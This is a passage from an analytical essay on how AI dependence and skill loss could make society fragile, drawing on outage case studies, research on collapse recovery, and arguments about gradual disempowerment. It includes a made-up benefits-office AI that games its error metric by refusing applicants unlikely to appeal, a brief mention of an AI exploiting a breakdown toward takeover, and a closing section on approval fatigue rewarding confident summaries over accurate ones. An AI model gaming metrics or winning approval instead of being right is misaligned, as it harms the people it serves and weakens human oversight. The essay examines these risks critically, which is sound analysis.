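Skill loss makes F4 more likely and much harder to fix. A company with too few planners can call back retired ones, but not if everyone who learned the job has died. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) warn, as Bainbridge did, that workers who delegate more and more may become less able to step in when a system fails. Their paper, *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, reviews other people's findings on how people and AI systems fail when they work together. It has no new measurements, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be.

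### How failures have gone so far

There has never been a long, widespread failure of AI in vital functions, and F1 is probably still false for most of them. The best evidence comes from failures of ordinary automation and software.

On June 1, 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected. The sensors recovered within about a minute. By then one of the copilots had pulled the nose up, and the plane soon stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew never recognized the stall. The plane hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude when the speed readings were unreliable.

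For the people in that plane, F1, F3 and F4 were all true. Their only stock was altitude, which ran out in minutes. The case also shows that even a very short failure can be disastrous if people respond badly to it. But F2 was false, since the icing affected one aircraft and the rest of aviation carried on. Other Airbus crews had lost their speed readings in the same way and kept control, so the outcome depended on how each crew responded. Pilots' lack of practice probably contributed to the crash, but confusing warnings and poor cockpit communication did too.

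The CrowdStrike fault of July 19, 2024 was much broader. The security company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines, hospitals, banks and some emergency call centers lost systems on the same day. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so a technician had to start each one in a special mode and delete a file. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days. Six days after the fault, CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its Windows installations were running again.

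Any competent technician could delete the file, but it had to be deleted from millions of computers. If each took 15 minutes, the repair would need more than two million hours of work, or about 1,000 people for a year. It took only days because thousands of organizations had their own technicians, who all worked at the same time. A society that had dismissed most of its technicians because AI did their work would have taken far longer.

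The fault came closer to meeting F2 than any other case here, but it was far from general. It hit less than 1% of Windows computers and none that ran other operating systems. Hospitals could postpone operations and work on paper for a few days, so F3 and F4 were false in most places.

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a series of outages that made many people wonder whether something larger was going on. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, systems failed at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA). The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them, and the companies also saw no evidence of a link or a cyberattack. If that is right, these were separate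 failures rather than a correlated failure, in which a shared cause or a chain reaction affects many systems. Within some of the affected organizations, however, a small fault spread widely.

Microsoft (2026) traced its outage to a hidden defect in the servers that connect users to their email. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat program had moved onto the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says these three conditions together would normally have been harmless, but with the defect they made servers stop responding. The service then automatically sent traffic elsewhere. A system that should have contained the problem also failed (Endicott, 2026, *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*). The outage reached 74 countries (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*) and lasted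 just under a day for some customers (Redmond, 2026, *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*).

The FAA's failure started when a technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, installed a router on a flawed fiber-optic line, which set off a flood of messages across the air traffic network, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centers that direct high-altitude flights, on backup lines as well as primary ones. The government stopped departures nationwide from about 3:30 to 8:15 p.m., and airlines canceled about 12,462 flights, though not all because of the stop, as Hanson (2026) notes in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. Airlines were still recovering the next day, when they canceled more than 2,500 flights and officials expected the effects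 to last for days, according to Weissert, Funk and Golden (2026) in *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to dig out*.

The air traffic controllers still knew how to direct planes but lacked reliable radar and radio. The failure did little lasting harm because passengers can wait, and a country can manage for a few hours with almost no departures. Patients on ventilators and towns without water have much less time.

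Only the NSA's outage that week had a reported connection to AI. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organizations rushed to install the fixes. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said some systems did "not come back up" after this patching, as Grantham-Philips and colleagues report. AI could indirectly cause correlated failures in this way even if no AI system stops working, because everyone who uses the same software has to patch it within the same few days.

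In all of these cases except the Air France crash, people restored most of the service within hours or days. This is fairly good evidence against F3 for ordinary software faults today. It is weaker evidence for a future in which the repair crews have shrunk or depend on the system that failed.

### When the AI itself goes away

A few researchers have studied what users do when they suddenly lose an AI service. In the spring of 2023, Italy's data protection authority pressed OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky used GitHub records to compare programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. In their first analysis, of about 8,000 users, the Italians' output fell by roughly half for two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools to get around the block. Their later analysis, of more than 36,000 users, found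 that less experienced programmers briefly produced more without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that investors traded fewer shares during ChatGPT outages, so some users apparently wait for it to come back. The customer support agents in the previous section kept some of their improvement when their AI assistant went down.

These findings are reassuring, but they come from an easy test. Italy lost access to ChatGPT only four months after its release, so the programmers had hardly had time to forget how to work without it, and their employers hadn't dismissed anyone on the assumption that it would always be there. Finishing their code two days late also didn't put any lives at risk. Repeating the study with people who have supervised AI agents for five years and have never done the job any other way would be more informative.

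### A catastrophe that causes another

The fragility argument resembles an older one about the climate. Spraying tiny reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, but the particles fall out within a few years, so somebody would have to keep replacing them. If the spraying stopped while greenhouse gas levels were still high, temperatures would quickly climb toward where they would have been without it. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013), in *Double catastrophe*, point out that this gives people a strong incentive to keep spraying. But a pandemic or a nuclear war might leave society unable to continue, and the rapid warming would then strike people who were already struggling to survive. Baum and his colleagues think human extinction is among the plausible worst cases.

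In both arguments, a society comes to need something that people must keep running, and the longer it has relied on that thing, the more harm stopping does. In the climate case, society collapses first and the spraying stops as a result, whereas in Forster's story the Machine fails first. But AI could also fail because of an earlier disaster, such as a severe pandemic that keeps the staff of power stations and data centers at home.

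Because a society that knows it needs AI will guard it well and fix ordinary faults quickly, the failures that last for weeks will tend to be those caused by disasters such as war. These disasters would also use up stocks, block roads and kill or injure the people who would have to do the work by hand. F2, F3 and F4 are therefore more likely to be true together than we would estimate by multiplying their separate probabilities. In the food example, a fallback capacity of 50% on a normal day might fall to 20% during a war.

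AI also has an advantage in this comparison, because people can practice running a hospital or a water company without it, unlike living through decades of warming packed into a few years. Refusing either technology has its own risks. Baum and colleagues conclude that the decision to spray depends on whether a global catastrophe is more likely with spraying or without it. AI might help to prevent pandemics and famines, and a society that gave it up to avoid dependence would lose that help.

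### Why dependence might not lead to collapse

One objection is that we already depend on electricity, and losing it hasn't made society collapse. When Spain and Portugal lost power on April 28, 2025, almost everyone had it back by the next morning. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, it took about 11 months to reconnect the last customers. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that the storm and its aftermath caused nearly 3,000 deaths, but Puerto Rican society did not collapse.

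This objection refutes the claim that dependence alone leads to collapse, since F1 has long been true of electricity. But Puerto Rico received generators, fuel and repair crews from elsewhere, and no outside help would be available if AI failed worldwide. Electricity grids are also separate, so a fault in Spain doesn't cause a blackout in Japan, whereas one AI model may serve customers on every continent.

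Electricity companies have also deliberately kept F4 partly false by maintaining some power stations that can start without outside power and having their engineers rehearse restarting the grid. Hospitals own diesel generators. Regulators require much of this, and it costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong. Society could maintain similar fallbacks for AI. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to push companies into automating work and putting profits before safety, and a team paid to stay in practice is an obvious cut. The comparison with electricity therefore suggests that societies can live with dependence if somebody makes them pay for a fallback.

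Another objection to premise F2 is that customers can switch if one company's service fails, because there are several AI providers, as well as models that people can run on their own machines. This objection is serious, and it would defeat F2 if the providers failed independently. Suppose, again for illustration, that there are three providers and that each is down 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, all three are down together only 0.0001% of the time, or about 30 seconds a year. But if a shared cause takes down all three 0.1% of the time, they are down together for almost nine hours a year, about a thousand times longer.

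Many things could make rival models fail together. They may run on the same type of chip, in the same company's data centers, on the same electricity grid or with the same networking software. In Microsoft's outage, its AI assistant Copilot went down along with email, although Microsoft said AI had not caused the problem. Customers who had bought a second AI model inside the same set of programs could have lost that too. The FAA's backup lines were also little help, because the flood of messages reached them.

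Some of these shared parts could fail much faster than others. If a war stopped the production of chips, the existing ones would keep working for years, giving people time to adapt. But a flaw in the software that controls those chips could stop all of them in an afternoon. Switching providers also requires spare capacity. If a company that does half of the world's AI work goes down, its rivals probably can't take on all its customers, and they may fail too if they try.

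A model on a local machine avoids many of these problems because it needs only power and working hardware. It could be a very good fallback for a hospital, but only if someone has already connected it to the patient records and checked that it works.

The last objection is that AI can repair AI. It is already good at finding software flaws, and a working system could presumably diagnose a broken one faster than people could. This seems right for most failures, and it would make F3 less likely. But it isn't true when the failure includes the system that does the repairs, as happens with Forster's Mending Apparatus. CrowdStrike's customers had a version of this problem, because the fault disabled the computers that needed the fix. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting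 them. That gap may close, and it matters less if the failure is an accident. If an AI system were exploiting the breakdown, people would also have to worry about a takeover.

Repair would also be slow if the AI still worked but nobody trusted it. Suppose investigators found a flaw that made every leading model give dangerous instructions in rare cases. Governments might order hospitals and power companies to stop using the models until someone could show they were safe. Aviation regulators did something similar after two crashes, grounding the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide in March 2019. US regulators did not let it fly again until November 2020. Airlines coped because they had other planes. Those 20 months were far longer than any of the outages above, which makes a loss of trust one of the more plausible ways for F3 to come true. But governments can usually make exceptions, and they would presumably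 turn a risky system back on if people were starving.

F3 therefore seems the hardest premise to satisfy. F1 could become true simply because AI is useful, and F4 could follow if companies save money on staff and equipment. But no modern software failure has been both nearly worldwide and weeks long, and producing one would probably take a war, a very bad shared flaw or a deliberate attack.

### What drills, stocks and different suppliers would do

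Manual drills weaken F4. They keep people in practice and expose problems such as dead radio batteries or missing phone numbers for farmers. They also shorten the delay before manual work starts. In the food example, that delay determined whether a country with 50% fallback capacity survived. But a drill held on a quiet Sunday with a full staff will make people overconfident, because a long failure would probably come with other emergencies.

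Stocks of food, fuel and medicine weaken F3, since a failure has to last longer before it does serious harm. Spare computers and an older version of the software that people know to be reliable would also help. Stocks do little for services that have to be produced at the moment people need them, such as emergency calls.

Using different suppliers weakens F2 only if they don't rely on the same underlying systems. A water company that pays two AI providers should find out whether both use the same data center. The FAA had bought many routers with the same weakness. The function that caused the flood was also enabled on more than 60 others of the same make, and the agency switched it off on those after the ground stop, according to Hanson.

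None of these measures makes F1 false. A government could make F1 false for some functions, for example by requiring that water pumps always have controls that work without AI.

The measure a society chooses may matter a lot. In the food example, the country with a fallback capacity of 10% could get through a 30-day failure either by storing 15 days of food instead of 7, or by training and equipping enough people to raise its fallback capacity to about 37%. The extra food is probably cheaper. But if the failure lasted 60 days, the country would need 30 days of stored food with a fallback capacity of 10%, compared with 14 days if it had raised that capacity to 37%.

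## Could people rebuild after a collapse if the skills were gone?

The fragility argument leads to an existential catastrophe only if its last premise, F5, is true and civilization never recovers from the collapse.

*Fruit-picking as an existential risk* points out that researchers rarely define recovery, and proposes defining it as regaining technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which a civilization could cause its own collapse. Under that definition, survivors who restarted the AI systems might count as recovered even if they had relearned nothing, and they would be as fragile as before. Most writers on collapse seem to mean a return to industrial society by recovery.

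### Why most writers expect recovery

The most detailed estimates come from two studies by Luisa Rodriguez. In the first, from 2020, Rodriguez considers whether humanity would die out within a generation or so if a catastrophe killed 50%, 90% or 99.99% of people. Even the worst case would leave 800,000 survivors, and Rodriguez thinks it "fairly unlikely" that they would die out. Between 1 and 2 billion people now live by subsistence farming, and many of them could carry on without global supply chains. Other survivors would have a "grace period" of roughly one to ten years, living on leftover food and supplies while they learned to farm, fish or hunt. Humanity could repopulate the planet from as few as 100 to 1,000 people.

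In the second study, drafted in 2019 and 2020 and published in 2022, Rodriguez considers whether the survivors' descendants would ever regain modern technology, assuming they have fallen back to hunting and gathering. People invented farming separately in several regions after the last ice age, so Rodriguez expects it to return quickly. Industry is harder to predict because it has arisen only once. Rodriguez guesses that it would take about 10,000 years to appear again if history were repeated, or 90,000 years if Britain's industrial revolution was a stroke of luck.

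Rodriguez then divides these times by 3 to 90, because survivors would have books, scrap metal and other things the first industrial societies lacked. That gives 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 years on the pessimistic guess. Humanity would probably not go extinct from natural causes in that time, so Rodriguez puts the chance of recovery between 97% and 99.99%. This assumes a natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 per year, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. With a risk of 1 in 14,000 per year, a much more cautious limit based on our own species alone, the chance of recovery on the pessimistic guess is 32% to 93%.

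Rodriguez warned on publication that parts of the draft were probably badly wrong. Rodriguez had also become somewhat more worried about permanent stagnation, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming harder than it was for the first farmers and could last for hundreds of thousands of years.

The philosopher William MacAskill is also optimistic in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to a summary of the chapter on collapse by the video channel A Happier World, he argues that if 99% of people died, the remaining 80 million would still have tools, buildings and humanity's accumulated knowledge. They would probably industrialize again, though this would be much harder if we had already burned the easily reached coal. Rodriguez is less worried about coal. One surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850.

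Others are less certain, including Ord, who lists unrecoverable collapse as a kind of existential catastrophe. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on the subject for the 2023 book *How Worlds Collapse*, wrote in a comment on A Happier World's script that unrecoverable collapse is unlikely, but we can't rule it out. Belfield thinks it matters more which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's.

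### Which of these estimates assume today's skills

MacAskill's argument that people could rebuild clearly depends on some survivors being aircraft engineers, organic chemists or people who understand agriculture. One example in the summary of his argument is Hiroshima, where water pumps and some trains were running again within days of the atomic bomb. But there were still people who knew how to run them, and the rest of Japan could send help. Neither Ord's definition nor Belfield's short summary specifies what the survivors can do.

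Rodriguez's first study also depends on existing skills, mainly those of subsistence farmers. If AI systems had taken over farming everywhere, including in the poorest countries, there would be no such farmers, and everyone would have to learn to farm during the grace period. Rodriguez knows this can go badly. More than 100 well-equipped explorers on the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. Rodriguez replies that survivors would have books, and found that a popular survival handbook contains nearly all the information such expeditions lacked. This shows that the information has been written down, but not that a hungry beginner could use it in time.

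Skill loss also undermines one of Rodriguez's calculations. If 8 million survivors lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. Rodriguez notes that the true figure is higher if the groups' fates are linked, and a missing skill could link them. If there were a 5% chance that nobody could learn to grow food before stored food ran out, the risk of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were.

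The second study depends much less on today's skills, because it assumes people have already lost industry and farming. Rodriguez gets the range of 3 to 90 by multiplying several factors, and written knowledge accounts for a factor of only 1.1 to 2. If every book were useless, the longest recovery time would rise from 33,000 years to about 36,000.

The largest factor, between 5 and 10, accounts for institutions and values that survive the collapse, such as property rights and respect for the scientific method. Rodriguez calls this factor very speculative, and an enfeebled society might have little of either to pass on, especially if its culture of learning had decayed as Russell fears. Without this factor, the pessimistic guess for rebuilding time becomes roughly 10,000 to 165,000 years. But with a natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 per year, people would still have more than an 80%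 chance of surviving that long.

So skill loss could greatly increase deaths in the first years but make much less difference to whether humanity eventually recovers. F5 would be true only if something killed everyone early on or kept later generations from making progress.

### How small groups lose skills

People might struggle to rebuild partly because small groups can get worse at difficult skills from one generation to the next. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) gives a mathematical model of how this happens. Suppose N people are learning to make fishing nets, and they all copy the best net maker of the previous generation. Most end up worse than their teacher, typically by α. But their results vary, by an amount that depends on β, and a few do better than the teacher through luck or experiment. The next generation then copies the best learner.

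More learners make a very good result more likely. Henrich assumes that results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. The best of N results then lies, on average, β(ε + ln N) above the typical one, where ε is a constant of about 0.577 and ln N is the natural logarithm of N. Subtracting what learners typically lose in copying gives the change per generation:

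change in average skill = −α + β(ε + ln N)

The skill holds steady when this equals zero, which happens at a critical number of learners:

N* = exp(α/β − ε)

The skill decays if fewer than N* people are learning it and improves if more are. Skills that are hard to copy have a high α/β. The values in this table are illustrative, because Henrich did not measure α or β for any real tool.

| α/β | Critical number of learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners | Change per generation with 100,000 learners |
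|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 616 | +0.5β | +5.1β |
| 9 | 4,550 | −1.5β | +3.1β |
| 12 | about 91,000 | −4.5β | +0.1β |

A moderately harder skill can therefore need far more learners. The same 1,000 people could slowly get better at making clubs while their grandchildren forgot how to make nets. If many people learned from their parents instead of the best expert, gains and losses would both slow, but the critical number would stay the same.

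Henrich used the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while people on the mainland had hundreds more. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians once made bone tools but stopped about 3,500 years ago, although their stone tools improved a little. Leaving out children, older people and whichever sex didn't practice a given craft, Henrich estimates that a skill had 800 to 1,000 learners. That would be enough people to keep up a skill with an α/β of 7, but not one with an α/β of 9.

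Other researchers dispute this explanation. The anthropologist Dwight Read criticized it in 2006. His later reply, *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, argues that data from hunter-gatherer groups contradict the idea that population size is the main influence on the complexity of their tools. Vaesen's *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* objects that the model makes strong assumptions about how skill is distributed and how well learners choose whom to copy. If there were a ceiling on how good a lucky learner could get, for example, adding more learners would soon stop helping. In 2016, Vaesen and three colleagues reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that it did not support population size as the explanation for past changes in cultural complexity.

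How much the Tasmanians lost is also uncertain. Henrich says that they lost "or never developed" tools such as boomerangs and spear-throwers, so some of the missing tools may never have been lost. Some archaeologists think that the Tasmanians gave up things that were no longer worth the effort in their climate. Henrich replies that the peoples of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar but colder place and had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. They had also stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. This comparison makes climate a less convincing explanation, but it doesn't show that the number of learners was the cause.

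*Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* defends the more general claim that small populations tend to lose complex technology by chance or because people pass it on incompletely. This seems plausible even if Henrich's equation is wrong about Tasmania, but nobody should use the equation to predict how many survivors a particular craft would need.

N is the number of people who are learning a skill and in touch with each other, so it can be tiny even in a large population. A country of 50 million might have only 300 apprentices who can repair a water pump without AI. Never-skilling lowers N long before any collapse. After a collapse, the survivors would include few learners and might have no good expert to copy. But N would rise again as the population grew and more people needed pumps. Rodriguez expects small groups to lose knowledge at first and larger ones to regain it later.

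### What books can't pass on

Henrich's learners copy other people, but survivors could also learn from books. A book doesn't get worse each time someone learns from it, so it can stop copying errors from building up. Of the world's roughly 2.6 million libraries, Rodriguez counts around 80,000 in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where paper lasts longer. Survivors could use these libraries to learn about germs, crop rotation and basic chemistry.

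People would have more trouble recovering tacit knowledge, which they learn by practicing with someone who already has it. A recipe gives the oven temperature, but a baker usually learns from another baker how the dough should feel. A finished example doesn't solve the problem either. Rodriguez notes that people mostly lost the ability to build in concrete and didn't regain it until 1824, even though the Pantheon and the Colosseum were still standing.

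The United States had a similar problem with Fogbank, a secret material in the W76 nuclear warhead. It stopped making Fogbank around 1989 and closed the plant. According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, the government decided in 2000 to make it again, but its nuclear weapons agency had lost almost all knowledge of how to do so. The agency acknowledged, in answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, that many experienced workers had retired. Government auditors found that it had kept few records.

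Engineers built a new plant and followed the old process as well as they could, but the material came out wrong. They eventually found that the original Fogbank had contained an essential impurity, which modern methods were removing. The original workers hadn't known the impurity mattered, so even perfect notes of what they knew might have left it out. Nukewatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, a comment on the Los Alamos laboratory's account, concludes that the government only needed to give the work some priority. The agency says the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old.

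The engineers succeeded without the original experts, but they had national laboratories, commercial suppliers and plenty of money. A village trying to make fertilizer would have none of these. Better records would have helped. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes how the Rocky Flats plant, which made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, left hundreds of boxes of reports, notebooks and welding procedures.

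In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons designers rely on tacit knowledge, the judgment they develop through years of designing and testing alongside experienced colleagues. If the work stopped for a generation, that judgment would die with the people who had it. Governments would still have blueprints and physics textbooks, but the bomb would be "uninvented" in the sense that they would partly have to invent it again. Perhaps only a few people have this kind of experience. Fialka's *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How* reports that one retired designer, John Richter, could claim 42 warheads, while China had built and tested 45 in its entire history.

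MacKenzie and Spinardi did not claim that reinvention would be impossible. Later designers would know that a nuclear bomb can work, which the first ones didn't, and they could buy much better computers and machine tools. Survivors of a collapse would likewise know that antibiotics, electric motors and vaccines are possible, and roughly how they work, but they would have to rebuild the tools needed to make them.

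Somebody developed every tacit skill for the first time without a teacher, so people can develop a lost one again. This can take decades or centuries, and many people can die in the meantime if the skill is surgery. The loss of tacit knowledge is therefore a good reason to expect a slow recovery, but it would be permanent only if some other obstacle, such as a ruined climate, kept people from relearning the skills.

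### Could stored AI models teach the survivors?

Survivors might also be able to learn from an AI model stored on a local computer, a possibility Rodriguez did not consider. A beginner could show it a photo of her yellowing bean plants and ask what to do, which is much easier than searching a library. As long as the computer worked, the model would also give grandchildren the same lessons it gave their grandparents, so copying errors would not build up as they do among Henrich's net makers.

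A stored model needs working hardware. The largest models require racks of specialized chips, but smaller ones run on an ordinary laptop. A carefully kept laptop might last ten or twenty years, and survivors could not build another, because making modern chips takes some of the most complicated factories in the world. The laptop would last through the grace period, when people would most need help, but not through a recovery that takes centuries. People would have to use those years to train teachers and write down what they had learned. The model would also have to be free of whatever flaw had caused the original failure.

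Power is a smaller problem. One solar panel can run a laptop for several hours on a sunny day, so a village could manage without a power station, although a data center could not.

The hardest requirement to meet is probably having people who can judge the AI's advice. A farmer soon sees whether her seeds have sprouted, but some mistakes become obvious only after the harm is done. A wrong planting date may ruin a village's harvest for the year, and badly canned meat can kill a family months later. An experienced farmer or cook might catch such mistakes in time, but people who had followed AI instructions all their lives would have little knowledge to check the advice against. They might not even notice that they had described the problem badly to the AI.

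A stored AI model would help less with tacit knowledge than with written knowledge. It could explain how to set a broken bone and comment on a video, but it couldn't guide the learner's hands. Survivors would do much better if each region also had a few people who had farmed, nursed or repaired pumps without AI. Those people could reject dangerous advice from the model and teach the parts that need practice.

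## Could people who have lost their skills still correct a wrong course?

In the fragility argument, people come to harm because the AI stops. In the lock-in argument, the AI can work without a hitch for centuries, and people come to harm because of what it is doing. The argument has five premises:

- **L1:** An AI-run arrangement is seriously wrong, or becomes so.
- **L2:** Correcting it takes human competence at four steps: people have to notice the fault, diagnose its cause, design an alternative, and switch over while vital services keep running.
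- **L3:** People have lost that competence and cannot regain it in time.
- **L4:** No AI help that people have good reason to trust fills the gap.
- **L5:** The fault lasts.

L1 is easy to accept, since people have always built faulty institutions. So far they have usually corrected them in the end. The four steps are easier to follow on a small scale, as in a badly run government office, though such an office wouldn't be an existential catastrophe even if it stayed bad for a thousand years.

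### A benefits office with the wrong goal

In a made-up example, a country lets AI decide who gets disability benefits. The agency wants as few mistakes as possible, and it counts a decision as a mistake only if the applicant appeals and wins. The AI lowers this count by refusing people who are unlikely to appeal, such as those with severe depression or no family. Payments go out on time and the official error rate falls every year, but 15% of the 200,000 people the AI refuses each year can't work.

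Before anyone can correct a wrong course, somebody has to notice it. Noticing takes little technical skill, but caseworkers used to do most of it, because they met applicants and saw what happened to them. Now nobody at the agency meets applicants, and those who suffer most are the least likely to complain. A priest or a landlord may still see that something is wrong.

Next, people have to diagnose the cause. More people are sleeping on the street, but rising rents could explain that. The best test is to draw a random sample of refused applications and have competent assessors decide them again. With 400 cases, they would find that about 15% of the refusals were wrong, give or take 3.5 percentage points. Ten assessors each deciding four cases a day would finish in two working weeks. But the assessors have to be able to judge for themselves whether a person can work, because an untrained reviewer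 who read the AI's well-written reasons would probably agree with nearly all of them.

Then somebody has to design an alternative. The agency could count mistakes by reviewing random cases instead of relying on appeals, but it would have to decide what "able to work" means and how many wrong payments it will accept to avoid one wrong refusal. A few dozen people who know medicine, law and administration could do this.

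Finally, the agency has to switch over without interrupting the payments that three million people need for food and rent. If it can give the AI a better goal and retrain it, the switch may take a few weeks. If the AI is beyond repair and people have to reassess everyone by hand, the job takes 750,000 working days, or a year's work for about 3,400 assessors.

The steps therefore need very different numbers of skilled people. Ten good assessors could expose the fault, and almost any country could afford to keep ten. The last step, replacing the AI, might take thousands, so the problem there is mostly dependence on the AI.

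### People who know what is wrong but can't change it

A fault can also last because the people who want to fix it don't get their way. In 2016, Australia's government automated a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that demanded money back from people who had received benefits. The scheme averaged a person's income over the whole year, so someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could seem to owe a large sum. Critics had publicly explained the mistake by early 2017, but the government carried on until November 2019, when it conceded in court that a debt based on such averages was unlawful. It later repaid hundreds of millions of dollars.

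Australians had the skills to notice, diagnose and fix the fault in the scheme. But the people who understood the fault had no power to end the scheme, and it was left in place by those who did.

We can tell the two problems apart by asking whether people could remove a fault if everyone in authority sincerely wanted to. In Australia they could have, but in the lock-in argument they couldn't, because they wouldn't know what was wrong or what to do instead. A voter whose party loses a fair election also fails to get her way, but her society can still correct its course once enough people agree with her.

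### Gradual disempowerment

The best-known argument that humanity could slowly lose control is more about power than competence. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start with why institutions serve people as well as they do. People have explicit means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and institutions can't function without people. A factory needs workers, so it has to pay them enough to turn up. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so it has reasons to keep them healthy and fairly content.

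80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by a careers advice organization, divides the argument into six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems are now roughly aligned with human interests.
2. Votes, consumer demand and the need for human labor and thought help to keep them so.
3. Systems that rely on AI instead will serve human interests less well.
4. AI may pursue the goals it receives more ruthlessly than human staff would, which makes any mismatch with human interests worse.
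5. A system that goes wrong can pull others with it, as when a rich industry gains influence over a government.
6. People could therefore lose their influence, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

In this scenario, companies and politicians hand over decisions to AI because it helps them beat their rivals, who then have to do the same. This can happen without any AI deceiving anyone or wanting power.

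Kulveit and colleagues compare a country where AI produces most of the wealth to a rentier state, which lives on income from natural resources such as oil. When a government depends on taxes, it needs a productive population, and taxpayers can demand something in return. A government with oil income mainly needs to control the wells, so it can ignore most of its citizens. A government that got most of its income from AI could be in the same position.

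The comparison with oil states isn't conclusive. Norway has grown rich on oil since the 1970s and is still one of the most democratic countries, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Governments also spend a great deal on retired people, who do little paid work but do vote. On the other hand, oil states still need human soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, so AI could make governments even less dependent on their people than oil has.

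Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of wealth and influence shrinks although they may be richer than ever, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even what they need. Suppose that people receive 60% of a country's income and AI-run companies keep the other 40%. If people's income grows by 3% a year and the companies' by 15%, then after 30 years people are about 2.4 times richer, but their share has fallen to about 5%. Many of them might not mind the smaller share, but the companies also want land and energy. If they bid up the price of food and housing fivefold in that time, people can afford only about half as much of each as before.

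As with Critch and Krueger's autonomous corporations, none of this requires people to lose their skills. In one of 80,000 Hours' examples, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI and the share price plummets because the AI had the better business strategy. The directors may still know exactly which human interest they were trying to protect. Gradual disempowerment can therefore make a fault last even if L3 is false.

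In another of its examples, government officials realize that they don't understand the AI behind key services well enough to change it. They still have their authority but lack competence, so the lock-in argument applies to them. Losing competence and losing influence could also make each other worse. A state that doesn't need educated workers has less reason to pay for schools, and people who don't understand how their institutions work may not notice that they are losing influence over them.

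### Do people who supervise AI stay competent?

Many people already supervise AI agents, which gives us some evidence about L2 and L3. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on how well people do this and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that supervising an AI gradually weakens the attention, judgment and expertise needed to do it.

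Overseeing an AI agent is hard partly because it produces plans, messages and file changes faster than its user can read them. It also repeatedly asks for permission, and users who have approved dozens of requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu of experienced software developers who supervised coding agents. As shortcuts, the developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are small automatic checks on parts of a program. In the benefits office, such a test might confirm that every payment reaches the right bank account without checking whether the agency refused the right people. The developers also lost familiarity with the code they had to review, which made even simple faults hard to find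 and fix.

This is good evidence that people who supervise AI often fail to notice its mistakes, but weaker evidence that they have lost the ability to find them. A developer who approves code without reading it may still be able to find the fault once somebody tells her there is one. To show that skills decay, Mitchell and colleagues cite the Polish colonoscopy study, but two longer studies did not replicate its result. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which people who wrote essays with AI had less connected brain activity. We would expect people's brains to be less busy while a machine helps them, whether or not they lose any skill.

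Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents. A search engine returns pages for a person to judge, they say, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorize partway through a long plan. They add that agents are changing faster than researchers can study how people cope with them. I still expect some adaptation, at least where mistakes quickly affect the person who approved them.

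The research also bears on L4. Developers often train AI on what users approve. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and users will then check even less. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility that nobody has yet measured at scale. If it exists, people who rely on AI advice because they have lost their own skills could end up with advisers that are better at winning approval than at being right.

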